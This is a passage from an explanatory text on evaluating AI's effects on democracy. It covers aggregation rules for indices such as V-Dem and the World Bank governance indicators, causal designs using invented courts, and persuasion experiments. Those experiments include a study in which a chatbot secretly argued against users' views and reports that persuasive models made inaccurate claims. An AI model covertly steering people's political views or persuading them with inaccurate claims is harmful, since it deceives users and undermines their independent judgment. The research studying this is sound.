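Equal weighting is itself a judgment that a point of access matters exactly as much as a point of independence. In the invented courts, the average rises from 0.667 to 0.683 with equal weights. If the evaluator gives access a weight of 0.31, independence 0.36 and reasoning 0.33, the average falls from 0.674 to 0.668. Moving less than three percentage points of weight from access to independence turns an improvement into a decline, and nobody could justify the choice of weights that precisely.

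An evaluator can also weight an index by accident. Waiting times are easy to collect, so the evaluator might have four measures of access and only one each of independence and reasoning. Averaging all six gives access two-thirds of the weight, and if the four access measures have the same scores, the index rises from 0.583 to 0.817. Averaging the measures within each aspect first prevents this. The World Bank's team takes a similar precaution, so a source with ten questions about the courts counts no more than a source with one.

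### Giving more weight to sources that agree

The World Bank's team doesn't weight its sources equally. It gives more weight to those it estimates to be more precise, much as V-Dem's measurement model does with individual experts. The weight of a source is

(1/σ²) / (1 + sum of 1/σ² for all the country's sources)

where σ² is the variance of the source's errors, on a scale where the true scores have a variance of 1 across countries.

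Suppose a country has ratings from two commercial firms, each with an error variance of 0.25, and a household survey with an error variance of 1. The values of 1/σ² are 4, 4 and 1, so each firm gets a weight of 4/10 = 0.4 and the survey gets 0.1. The remaining 0.1 pulls the estimate towards the world average. If both firms rate the courts at −0.5, the survey puts them at +0.5 and the world average is zero, then

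estimate = 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.35

With equal weights, the three sources would average −0.17.

Nobody can observe a source's errors directly, so the model estimates them from how closely the sources agree. The two firms get a high weight because their ratings go up and down together across many countries. That weight is justified if they agree because both are accurate. But their analysts may read the same newspapers, and Kaufmann and Kraay accept that the firms should then get less weight.

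Shared errors also make the result look too certain. With three independent sources, the standard error in this example is 1/√10 = 0.32. If one firm copied the other, only two sources would be independent, and the standard error would be at least 1/√6 = 0.41.

Hawken and Munck argue that weighting sources by how well they agree means mistaking "consensus for truth", or reliability for validity. They also found that it favours ratings by commercial firms, which had an average correlation of 0.552 with the other sources, over surveys of the public, which had one of 0.323. GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, a summary of the dispute, lists the related complaint that commercial data slant the results towards the priorities of business elites. Weighting by agreement would make any such slant worse.

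Kaufmann and Kraay reply with two tests. They reason that commercial firms are more likely to share errors with one another than with surveys of company managers. If shared errors were important, the firms' ratings should correlate more strongly with one another than with the surveys, but this was not the case for five of the six governance indicators. The second test checks whether the firms had been adjusting their ratings to match, which would have made the correlations among those ratings rise over time. They showed little sign of rising after 2005.

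This evidence is useful, but managers and risk analysts may follow the same business news, and the test would not detect errors that both groups share. Kaufmann and Kraay themselves call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

In the other test, they recalculated the scores with equal weights for all sources. In 2023 the new scores correlated with the official ones at 0.97 for Rule of Law and up to 0.99 for the other indicators. Yet for 17 percent of countries, the equally weighted Rule of Law score fell outside the official score's 90 percent margin of error, so the choice of weights mattered more for these countries than the published uncertainty suggests.

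Equal weights don't fully resolve the objection, because if eight of a country's ten sources share an error, those eight still have 80 percent of the weight.

The 2025 revision still weights sources by estimated precision, but it no longer bases each source's weight on a new estimate of its errors every year. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 35 times, leaving out a different source each time, and found correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with the full version. This shows that no single source dominates, but it can't rule out an error shared by several sources, because the others remain when one is removed.

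### Matching the aggregation rule to the concept

The political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen argued in 2002 that the rule for combining indicators into an index should follow from a theory of how the parts of the concept being measured fit together. Gary Goertz developed the point in later work. *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data* (Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues, 2016) summarises the resulting advice.

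The first step is to decide whether the indicators are symptoms of the concept or parts of it. A fever and a cough, for example, are symptoms of an infection. If several indicators are symptoms of the same thing, each measures it imperfectly, and averaging them lets their errors cancel out. Goertz argues that competitive elections are part of what democracy is, not a symptom of it.

When each indicator measures one part of a concept, the rule for combining them depends on whether one part can replace another. The index should use the maximum if any single part is enough, and the minimum or the product if every part is necessary. An average is appropriate only if strength in one part makes up for weakness in another.

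Democracy Matrix, which rates the quality of democracy using V-Dem's data, mostly uses the geometric mean as a compromise. For three parts, this is the cube root of their product. A high score can partly make up for a low one, but only a little when the scores are far apart. Democracy Matrix uses plain multiplication sparingly because the result shrinks as the number of parts grows. If each part scores 0.8, the product is 0.51 for three parts and 0.11 for ten.

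The rules give these results for the invented courts:

| Rule | What it assumes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A gain of 0.1 in one aspect offsets a loss of 0.1 in another | 0.667 | 0.683 |
| Geometric mean | Doubling one aspect offsets halving another | 0.654 | 0.629 |
| Product | Each aspect matters only as far as the others are present | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Minimum | Only the weakest aspect matters | 0.50 | 0.35 |
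| Maximum | One good aspect is enough | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The mean rises because access rose by as much as independence fell, and reasoning improved slightly. The geometric mean falls because independence fell by more than half, while access did not quite double.

The arithmetic mean is hard to defend for these courts because it lets speed make up for a lack of independence, which a fair court must have. A score of 68 percent overstates the fairness of a court that decides promptly but whose judges can't rule against the government. The minimum and the geometric mean are closer to the concept of a fair court. The arithmetic mean would suit tasks such as combining two panels of lawyers' ratings of the same decisions, because both panels are trying to measure the same thing.

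The minimum can miss a large decline in an aspect that isn't the lowest. If independence rose from 0.35 to 0.36 while access fell from 0.95 to 0.40, the minimum would show a small improvement. The minimum also tends to select the score with the largest downward error. If three aspects all have a true score of 0.70 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.10, the lowest of the three will average about 0.62.

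### V-Dem's compromise

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Coppedge and colleagues see good arguments both for treating each component as necessary and for letting strength in one compensate for weakness in another. The right to vote means little if the opposition can't stand for election. On the other hand, women could not vote in Swiss national elections before 1971, but Switzerland was still less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini because people could organise and read independent newspapers.

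As the team had no strong reason to prefer either argument, the index gives them equal weight:

average part = officials/8 + suffrage/8 + elections/4 + association/4 + expression/4

product part = officials × suffrage × elections × association × expression

score = (average part + product part) / 2

The officials and suffrage indicators count half as much as the others in the averaged part of the score because a country can do well on them by satisfying formal rules.

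Take a country that scores 1 on officials and suffrage and 0.8 on the other three. The average part is 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85, and the product part is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so

score = (0.85 + 0.512) / 2 = 0.681

Now suppose the government uses AI to find and remove criticism online, and freedom of expression falls to 0.4. The average part drops to 0.75 and the product part to 0.256, so

score = (0.75 + 0.256) / 2 = 0.503

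The total loss is 0.178. In a country where elections and association score 0.4, the same fall in expression would lower the index from 0.389 to 0.307, a loss of 0.082. The censorship is equally severe in both countries, but the index falls more than twice as far in the more democratic one.

The same thing happens in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds courts and other limits on government to the electoral score. If P is the electoral score and L is the score for these limits, then

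score = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The team chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect score for limits on government (L) scores exactly 0.5 overall. If an AI system weakened the courts enough to lower L by 0.10, the index would fall by 0.067 in a country with an electoral score of 0.9, but by only 0.032 in a country with an electoral score of 0.3. A researcher comparing these drops might conclude that AI does more damage in democracies, but the difference comes from the formula. Comparing the changes in L directly avoids this mistake.

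### Why high correlations don't protect a single country

Coppedge and colleagues checked the electoral index against several other formulas, including a pure average, a pure product, versions that doubled the weight of either part, and one that counted suffrage six times as heavily as the other components in the average. The official scores correlated with all of them at 0.94 to 0.99. The researchers explain that most of the components are strongly correlated, so countries with clean elections usually have a free press too.

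The choice of formula therefore makes little difference when comparing Denmark with North Korea, but it can make a large difference to a single country's score. Scores from two formulas can correlate strongly even if their average levels differ, and the more multiplicative formulas give lower scores. The country with the censored internet scores 0.503 on the official formula, just above 0.5, the level at which countries tend to count as electoral democracies in a minimal sense. A pure average would give it 0.75 and a pure product 0.256.

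The direction of change can also differ. Suppose another country scores 1 on officials and suffrage and 0.6 on everything else. Its government then uses software to correct the voter rolls and censor critics, which raises its clean elections score to 0.9 and lowers its expression score to 0.35.

| Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pure average | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pure product | 0.22 | 0.19 |
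| V-Dem's formula | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A single country whose trend depends on the formula would barely affect a correlation across 180 countries. To check whether a country's trend is robust, an evaluator has to recalculate it with each formula.

### An index of vulnerability to AI

In 2026 researchers released a pilot version of CORDA, an index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to AI-amplified democratic backsliding. It covers five drivers of backsliding: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, weak state capacity and polarisation. A higher score means a country is less vulnerable. Scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and the ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies.

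Denmark's score could come from how it handles AI or from having good institutions in general. Only 29 of the indicators are specific to AI, while the other 88 measure the health of democracy more broadly. If every indicator had the same weight, the AI indicators would supply

29 / (29 + 88) = 24.8 percent of the score

The AI indicators could account for at most 24.8 points of the 57.6-point gap between Denmark and China, and only if Denmark had scored 100 on all of them and China had scored 0. The general indicators would account for at least the other 32.8 points. The AI indicators' true share depends on how they are spread across the five drivers, but CORDA seems to measure mainly democratic health, with a smaller AI component.

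The team deliberately included the general indicators so that a given level of AI capability would count more heavily against an authoritarian state. That is defensible in a measure of vulnerability, just as a map of flood risk should include the height of the land as well as the expected rainfall. But researchers can't use the total score to test whether AI harms democracy, because the state of democracy already makes up most of it. It would help to publish the AI indicators as a separate score, and to rank the countries again with those indicators left out. If the ranking hardly changed, the AI data would be adding little.

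Missing data could reduce AI's share of the score further. CORDA counts an indicator only for countries that have data on it and doesn't penalise the others. Data on AI are new and probably scarcest in poorer countries. If a country lacked 15 of the 29 AI indicators and nothing else, the AI share of its score would fall to 14/102, or 14 percent, under equal weights. Its score would then measure something different from the score of a country with complete data.

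The team tried other ways of filling gaps, rescaling and weighting, and the ranking almost always stayed the same. It did change when they used a different aggregation rule. New Zealand ranks 10th with the ordinary mean and 19th with the geometric mean, because its polarisation score is weak compared with its other four scores.

The choice of mean can change which country ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, one country scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on the fifth, polarisation, while another scores 68 on all five. The first leads by 70 to 68 on the arithmetic mean but trails by 66 to 68 on the geometric mean.

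The team chose the ordinary mean for simplicity and acknowledges that it lets strong drivers compensate for weak ones. Simplicity is a poor reason if severe polarisation can bring down a democracy with an efficient civil service. But the geometric mean isn't clearly better here, since the team found that the polarisation indicators are much less consistent with one another than those for the other drivers. Switching to it would give more influence to polarisation, the part of the index that is hardest to interpret.

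New Zealand's rank is therefore too uncertain to report as a finding. When Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido-Lobatón introduced the World Bank's indicators in 1999, they also warned that very precise rankings were misleading because the margins of error were so large. CORDA's scores for the separate drivers are more useful than its ranking, particularly to a government that wants to know what to fix. The pilot also leaves out AI's possible benefits, so a country gets no credit for using AI to improve public debate.

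### When to publish a dashboard instead

A dashboard shows several scores side by side without combining them. International IDEA's (2026) Global State of Democracy Indices take this approach, using 155 indicators for 174 countries but providing no single index of democracy. The World Bank's team also keeps its six governance scores separate. Jiang and colleagues argue that a combined score would be too broad to interpret. Many sources also contribute to more than one of the six scores, so the scores are correlated partly because they share data, and the team would struggle to calculate a reliable margin of error for a combined score.

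An evaluator of AI should publish a dashboard of the separate indicators when reasonable aggregation rules give opposite directions of change. For the invented courts, the mean rises while the geometric mean and the minimum fall. A dashboard would show that access improved and independence fell sharply, which readers couldn't learn from a single score of 0.683 or 0.629.

Separate scores are also better when different people can act on each one. A court manager can shorten a queue, but it may take a new law to stop the ministry from influencing the drafts.

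A single score makes sense when the indicators are repeated readings of one thing, or when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. Even then, a mean may not be necessary. Before the trial begins, the evaluator and the ministry could agree to suspend the system if any aspect scores below 0.60. An independence score of 0.35 would then trigger suspension, even if the courts had become much faster. This rule works like taking the minimum score, but it also lets everyone see which aspect failed.

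With a dashboard, the ministry could announce only that access has risen to 0.95, and a reader faced with 155 separate indicators may not know where to look. The evaluator can limit both problems by choosing a few aspects before the results arrive and always showing them in the same table. If readers insist on a single figure, the evaluator can add one below the table, along with the results of the other combining rules.

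### Why the formula matters more for AI

Country indices usually give similar results under different formulas, but an assessment of a single AI system may not. Developers sell these systems to courts and agencies to save time and money, so speed is likely to improve even when something else gets worse. In a simple average of the indicators, that improvement can cancel out the harm the evaluator was looking for. This problem, called compensation, is therefore more serious in assessments of AI than in comparisons of countries.

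Weighting indicators by how closely they agree is also riskier when several come from language models. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. If an evaluator combined five models' ratings of court decisions with ratings from one panel of lawyers, a method like the World Bank's would treat the models' agreement as evidence of precision and give the lawyers little influence.

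Unlike the World Bank's team, the evaluator here can plant known faults in test decisions and count how many each model and each lawyer finds. The evaluator can then base the weights on measured errors instead of agreement, though this works only for faults that someone has thought to plant.

Data on AI's effects is also easier to withhold than ratings of a country's institutions. A government can't stop foreign experts from rating its courts, but a vendor can refuse to share the logs that show how often judges change the AI's drafts. The evaluator should ask for the contract to guarantee access to those logs before the courts start using the system, and show any refusal as a gap in the published table.

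## Separating AI's effect from other causes

The invented courts' score, calculated as a geometric mean, fell from 0.654 to 0.629 in the three years after the AI system was introduced, and the justice minister asks whether the system caused the fall. To answer, the evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning the score the courts would have had without the system, from other courts, other countries or an experiment. Improving the indicators or the formula can't replace that estimate.

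### Why a falling index says little about AI

A country that adopted AI in recent years had a fair chance of becoming less democratic for other reasons. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), almost 40 percent of the world's population lives in countries moving towards autocracy, and about 5 percent lives in countries moving towards democracy.

Governments also don't adopt AI at random. A ministry is most likely to buy drafting software for courts that are already struggling. Suppose it installs the system in the 10 most overloaded of its 30 courts, where judicial independence scores had been falling by 0.03 a year, compared with 0.01 a year in the other 20. At those rates, the 10 courts will lose 0.06 more than the others over three years, even if the system has no effect.

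Comparing countries does little to separate AI's effect from other causes. AI reached most countries at about the same time, and a harm that affects them all equally would not show up as a difference between them.

Yearly indices are also too slow. Suppose the courts' vendor updates the system in February, June and October. The June version favours the government, which lowers judicial independence by 0.06 until the October version corrects the fault. Averaged over the year, those four months lower the annual score by only 0.02. If the index comes out the following spring, even that small drop becomes visible only half a year after the faulty version was replaced.

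### A regression across 72 countries

Researchers have nevertheless looked for AI's effect in national scores. Chehoudi, in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, studied 72 countries that had published national AI strategies, using data from 2010 to 2023. Greater AI development was associated with lower levels of democracy. Chehoudi suggests that countries with well-established parliamentary systems may manage AI's negative effects better than those with presidential systems.

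The method, a two-way fixed effects model, removes lasting differences between countries and changes that all countries share in a given year. Take two invented countries:

| Country | AI development | Democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 → 60 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| B | 20 → 30 | 0.60 → 0.59 |

It doesn't matter that A is more democratic than B, because the model uses only the changes. AI development rose by 30 points more in A, and democracy fell by 0.05 more, so

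estimated effect = −0.05 / 30 = −0.0017 per point of AI development

Following the same countries over time is better than comparing rich democracies with poor autocracies in a single year, but a decline in democracy could still be the cause of AI development rather than its result. A government that is becoming more repressive may invest in AI to watch its critics, and the public may also resist AI less in such countries. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used surveys from 47 countries and found that attitudes to AI tend to be less favourable where democracy is stronger. This is also a correlation, and people in an autocracy may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Timing is a useful check, because if democracy usually starts to decline before AI development rises, AI is unlikely to have started the decline.

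Wealth is another possible explanation. The model accounts for lasting differences in wealth between countries, but not for changes in a country's wealth over time. If an oil exporter's income doubles, its government can afford both a national AI programme and a larger secret police. AI development then rises while democracy falls, although neither affects the other. *Policy, Governance, and Technology*, a study of 155 countries from 2020 to 2024, identifies human capital, data availability, infrastructure and innovation capacity as the strongest predictors of a country's readiness for AI, and money helps to buy all four. A researcher can add income to the regression, but if AI itself makes a country richer, doing so also removes any effect that AI has on democracy through growth.

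The two indices may also share data. Suppose an AI index gives 70 percent of its weight to technology and 30 percent to good governance. Assume that the technology score is unrelated to democracy, that the governance score is identical to the democracy score, and that both vary equally across countries. Then

correlation between the AI index and democracy = 0.3 / √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.39

The correlation comes entirely from the shared data. Because it is positive, this kind of overlap would hide a negative association like Chehoudi's rather than create one. But if the AI measure counts something that lowers a democracy score by definition, such as automated censorship, the regression would associate AI development with less democracy simply because both measures count censorship.

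Even without these problems, the regression would miss any harm that AI does everywhere at once, because it removes changes that all countries share. Its data also end in 2023, so they include only one full year after ChatGPT's release. Chehoudi's result is a good reason to study the countries where AI development rose and democracy fell, but it doesn't estimate AI's effect on democracy there.

### The large persuasion experiments of 2025

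An experimenter can estimate what would have happened without the AI by deciding at random who uses it. With enough people, users and non-users will be similar in wealth, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the AI or from chance.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three such experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements on 707 political issues from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. The average chat lasted nine minutes.

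On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise these figures to an estimated 15.9 and 26.5. In a follow-up with participants from one experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

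In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI model changes voters' support for candidates. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate the model favoured rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger on people who opposed that candidate. Brewminate reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris model, while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. The shift was about ten points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and at least ten points in a test on a Massachusetts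 proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The difference between the American presidential race and the others is plausible, because most Americans had held firm opinions of Trump for years and few had thought much about psychedelics.

These experiments show that the conversations changed what people reported, but they provide little evidence of how often such conversations occur. The experimenters paid people to take part and chose the topic. In Lin's study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot.

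### Eight weeks of ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment, run before the 2026 midterms, that tested what happens when people choose their own topics. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The researchers chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as the issue because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money.

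For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject was relevant. Everyone else used the normal version. At the end, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment |
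|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. The two shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points on the study's 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to about 1 and 12 points out of 100. The larger shift is close to the 15 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who disagreed with the model, so the 2025 results seem to hold for open persuasion.

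The hidden version had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income, raising it in about 3.4 percent of the treatment group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered a mention. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform, and by the end 60 percent had encountered one.

To estimate the effect on people who actually received an argument, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in exposure. Being in the treatment group raised the chance of hearing at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so

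effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

The reported effect, calculated from unrounded data, is 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who had more conversations containing hidden attempts were no more persuaded. This is probably because a few sentences in a chat about household budgets are much weaker than a sustained argument. The median hidden attempt devoted 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

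Timing explains part of the tenfold gap between the two treatments. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many users had last heard a hidden argument days or weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect on opinions about basic income faded as fast as the effect in the British experiment, about 0.14 of the 0.36 would be left after a month, which would still be four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

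The experiment may also understate how far a determined company could sway users. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. But users rated even this restrained version as more biased than the normal chatbot and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers also expect smaller effects on issues more polarised than basic income.

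### From attitudes to votes and institutions

Someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate still votes for the opponent. The number of votes that change depends on how many people are near the middle.

Suppose that 40 percent of voters rate a candidate below 10, another 40 percent rate the candidate above 90, and the remaining 20 percent are spread evenly between 10 and 90. Everyone votes for the candidate if their rating is above 50. If all of them move up by 4 points, only those who started between 46 and 50 change their vote:

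20% × 4/80 = 1% of voters

If the whole electorate were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same shift would change 4 percent of votes. This helps explain why an open conversation changed so many answers about basic income, on which few people have firm views. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

People may report a new opinion and then not vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly addresses this gap by studying actions as well as attitudes, though voting in a national election takes more commitment than most actions a researcher can test online.

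Even if AI changed an election's result, that wouldn't by itself mean it had damaged the institution. Campaigns exist to persuade people, and an election may be just as free and fair if voters hear good arguments from a chatbot rather than a neighbour. An evaluator needs evidence of something more, such as deception, hidden control by one company, or parties' unequal access to the technology. Deception is a realistic concern, since an average of 16 percent of the models' claims in the British experiments were inaccurate, rising to about 30 percent in the most persuasive combinations. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, so fact-checking won't catch everything.

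Some experiments measure outcomes more directly related to democratic institutions. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-generated material meant to prepare them for false claims about elections. They measured belief in such claims just before the 2024 election and again with 4,385 voters the week after. A lasting change in whether voters believe officials count votes honestly would be more relevant to the electoral system than a change in support for Harris or Trump.

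AI can also help. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) tested a neutral chatbot with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the opposing party. An evaluation of persuasion alone would miss these gains.

### A rough bound for the 2026 midterms

An evaluator can combine the experimental results with data on exposure to see how large an effect could plausibly be. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026. Eight percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Suppose each of them moved by 4 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the largest shift in Lin's American experiment. The average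 shift across all adults would be

0.08 × 4 = 0.32 points

The calculation depends on several assumptions, some of which make the result too high and others too low.

| Assumption | What the evidence suggests | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Every user has a persuasive conversation | Most political questions to chatbots are factual | Too high |
| All users move towards the same side | Different chatbots and users may pull in different directions | Too high |
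| The effect lasts until election day | About a third remained after a month in Lin's study | Too high |
| Nobody moves by more than 4 points | The average shift was about 10 in Canada and Poland | Too low |
| AI reaches only people who ask a chatbot about the election | Campaigns also send AI-written texts, and search engines show AI summaries | Too low |
| Users don't influence anyone else | People discuss politics with friends and family | Too low or too high |

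The first assumption is probably the least realistic. Data from Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues, show how rarely people ask a chatbot for advice on how to vote. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. That is roughly one in fifty of the election conversations. If the same fraction of the 8 percent asked for a recommendation and only they moved by 4 points, then

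0.08 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.006 points

This figure is also approximate because it treats a share of conversations as a share of people, and because a factual answer can influence a voter who didn't ask for advice.

The 8 percent depends heavily on how the question is worded. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that in a May poll of 1,892 people, 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, about 56 percent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent sometimes did. Both measures are broader than use for a particular election, because the first counts plans and the second covers politics in general. But if 15 percent of people each moved by 10 points, the average shift would be 1.5 points, more than 200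 times the result based on voting recommendations.

Hidden persuasion requires a different calculation, because it could reach people who never ask about politics. Van Green reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. If one company could steer them all, and each moved by the roughly 1.25 points out of 100 that the hidden treatment achieved, the average shift would be

0.50 × 1.25 = 0.6 points

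This is almost twice the basic estimate, although the effect on each person is much smaller. The figure is generous for an election, because no company controls every chatbot and Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

An average shift of 0.32 points would be negligible in most races but could decide a very close one. If 8 percent of a district's 300,000 voters use chatbots for election information, that is 24,000 people. In the earlier example with few undecided voters, a 4-point shift changed 1 percent of votes. Here that would be 240 votes, and since each vote moves from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 480, which could decide a race closer than that. The effect would also be larger where chatbot use is concentrated. Caucus AI found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to use chatbots. If 30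 percent of voters in a university town used them, the average shift there would be 1.2 points, which the national average would not show.

Campaigns can also start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that text voters for candidates and can hold thousands of conversations a day, sometimes to change voters' minds. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, although traditional methods can currently reach more people. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that people in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will transform it or just add to an annoying tool. The models are also getting better at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based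 dialogue* (2026), the human competitors included four world debating champions.

The bound makes it reasonably safe to conclude that voters' own questions to chatbots are very unlikely to have moved national opinion by several points in 2026. The bound doesn't rule out an effect in a close race, and it will be out of date by 2028 if many more people use chatbots for politics or campaigns send many more automated texts.

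### What a government can randomise

Democracy researchers have the same attribution problem. They can't randomly assign constitutions to countries, so they too compare countries that differ in many ways, and their answer may depend on which index they choose. The problem is worse for AI's national effects because countries don't adopt AI far enough apart in time. Countries adopted universal suffrage decades apart, which allows some comparison, but the same chatbot can reach most of them within weeks and change again before the next yearly index scores.

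Isolating the effect of a single AI system inside an institution is easier than the problem democracy researchers faced, because a ministry that is about to install software decides who gets it and when, and can choose by lottery.

The lottery can assign individual claims, judges or whole courts. In the invented country, the ministry could randomly send half of the claims in each court to the AI system and half to clerks. That would give a precise estimate of the system's effect on waiting times and the quality of reasons. It would be a poor way to measure the effect on judicial independence, because every judge would handle both kinds of draft, and a judge who got used to signing machine drafts might start signing clerks' drafts just as quickly. Both groups of claims would then get less scrutiny, and the difference between them would be small. Assigning whole courts avoids most of this problem,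 but the estimate is less precise because there are far fewer courts than claims.

If a lottery is impossible, the evaluator can compare the change in courts that adopted the system with the change in courts that didn't:

effect = change in courts with the system − change in courts without it

This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for some courts being better to begin with. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. The 10 overloaded courts described earlier would violate this assumption, because their independence was already falling faster. Researchers would see the difference in several years of data from before the system arrived.

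### Staggered adoption in the invented courts

Ministries usually install software in stages. Suppose the justice ministry divides its 30 lower courts into three groups of ten by lottery. The first group gets the AI system at the start of year 1, the second at the start of year 2 and the third at the start of year 3. At the end of each year, every judge takes the same test, which contains draft decisions with serious planted errors. The table shows the percentage of flawed drafts that judges correct.

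| Courts | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Second group | 72 | 69 | 54 |
| Third group | 68 | 65 | 62 |

In year 1, the first group's result fell by 15 points. It also fell by 3 points in each of the groups without the system, perhaps because judges had more claims to handle or because that year's test was harder. So

effect after one year = −15 − (−3) = −12 points

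The second group's result fell by 15 points in its first year with the system, while the third group's fell by 3, which again gives an effect of −12. Finding the same effect in different courts and a different year makes it less likely that a coincidence, such as a scandal affecting the first group, explains the result.

Over two years, the first group fell by 25 points and the third by 6:

effect after two years = −25 − (−6) = −19 points

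The staggered design attributes 6 of the 25 points to other causes, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 25 to the system. The staggered design also shows that the damage continues to grow after the first year, though more slowly.

The evaluator must compare each group only with courts that don't have the system yet. Using the first group as the comparison for the second in year 2 would understate the effect, even though the courts are similar and the first group's software didn't change. The first group was still getting worse, by 10 points that year, so the estimated effect would be −15 − (−10) = −5 points, less than half the correct figure. A standard two-way fixed effects regression can mix these bad comparisons with the good ones. The same error could affect Chehoudi's estimate, because countries developed AI at different times and its effects may build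 up slowly.

With only 30 courts, chance matters. If the yearly change varies between courts with a standard deviation of 6 points, then

standard error of the first-year effect = √(6²/10 + 6²/20) = 2.3 points

The first-year effect is therefore plausibly between about −17 and −7. The system almost certainly made judges less likely to correct a flawed draft, but how much less is uncertain.

The comparison ends in year 3, when the last group of courts gets the system. The ministry could extend it by keeping a few courts on the old procedure for longer, but people with claims there would wait perhaps 180 days for a decision instead of 60. The ministry and the public, as well as the evaluator, should help decide whether the additional evidence justifies that delay.

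### When the untouched courts are affected too

Staggered adoption can isolate an AI system's effect only if the system doesn't affect courts without it. But judges transfer between courts and lawyers work in several of them, so its influence can spread.

Suppose that, of the 20 courts without the system in year 1, 10 regularly share judges with courts that have it, and the other 10 are too remote to do so. The share of flawed drafts that judges correct falls by 5 points in the first 10 and by 1 point in the remote ones. The average is the 3-point fall in the table, but much of that fall may come from judges who picked up the habit of signing drafts in other courts. Using only the remote courts for comparison gives

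effect after one year = −15 − (−1) = −14 points

The original estimate of −12 understated the harm because the comparison group had suffered some of the same harm. It also left out the courts that share judges, which lost about 4 points without using the system.

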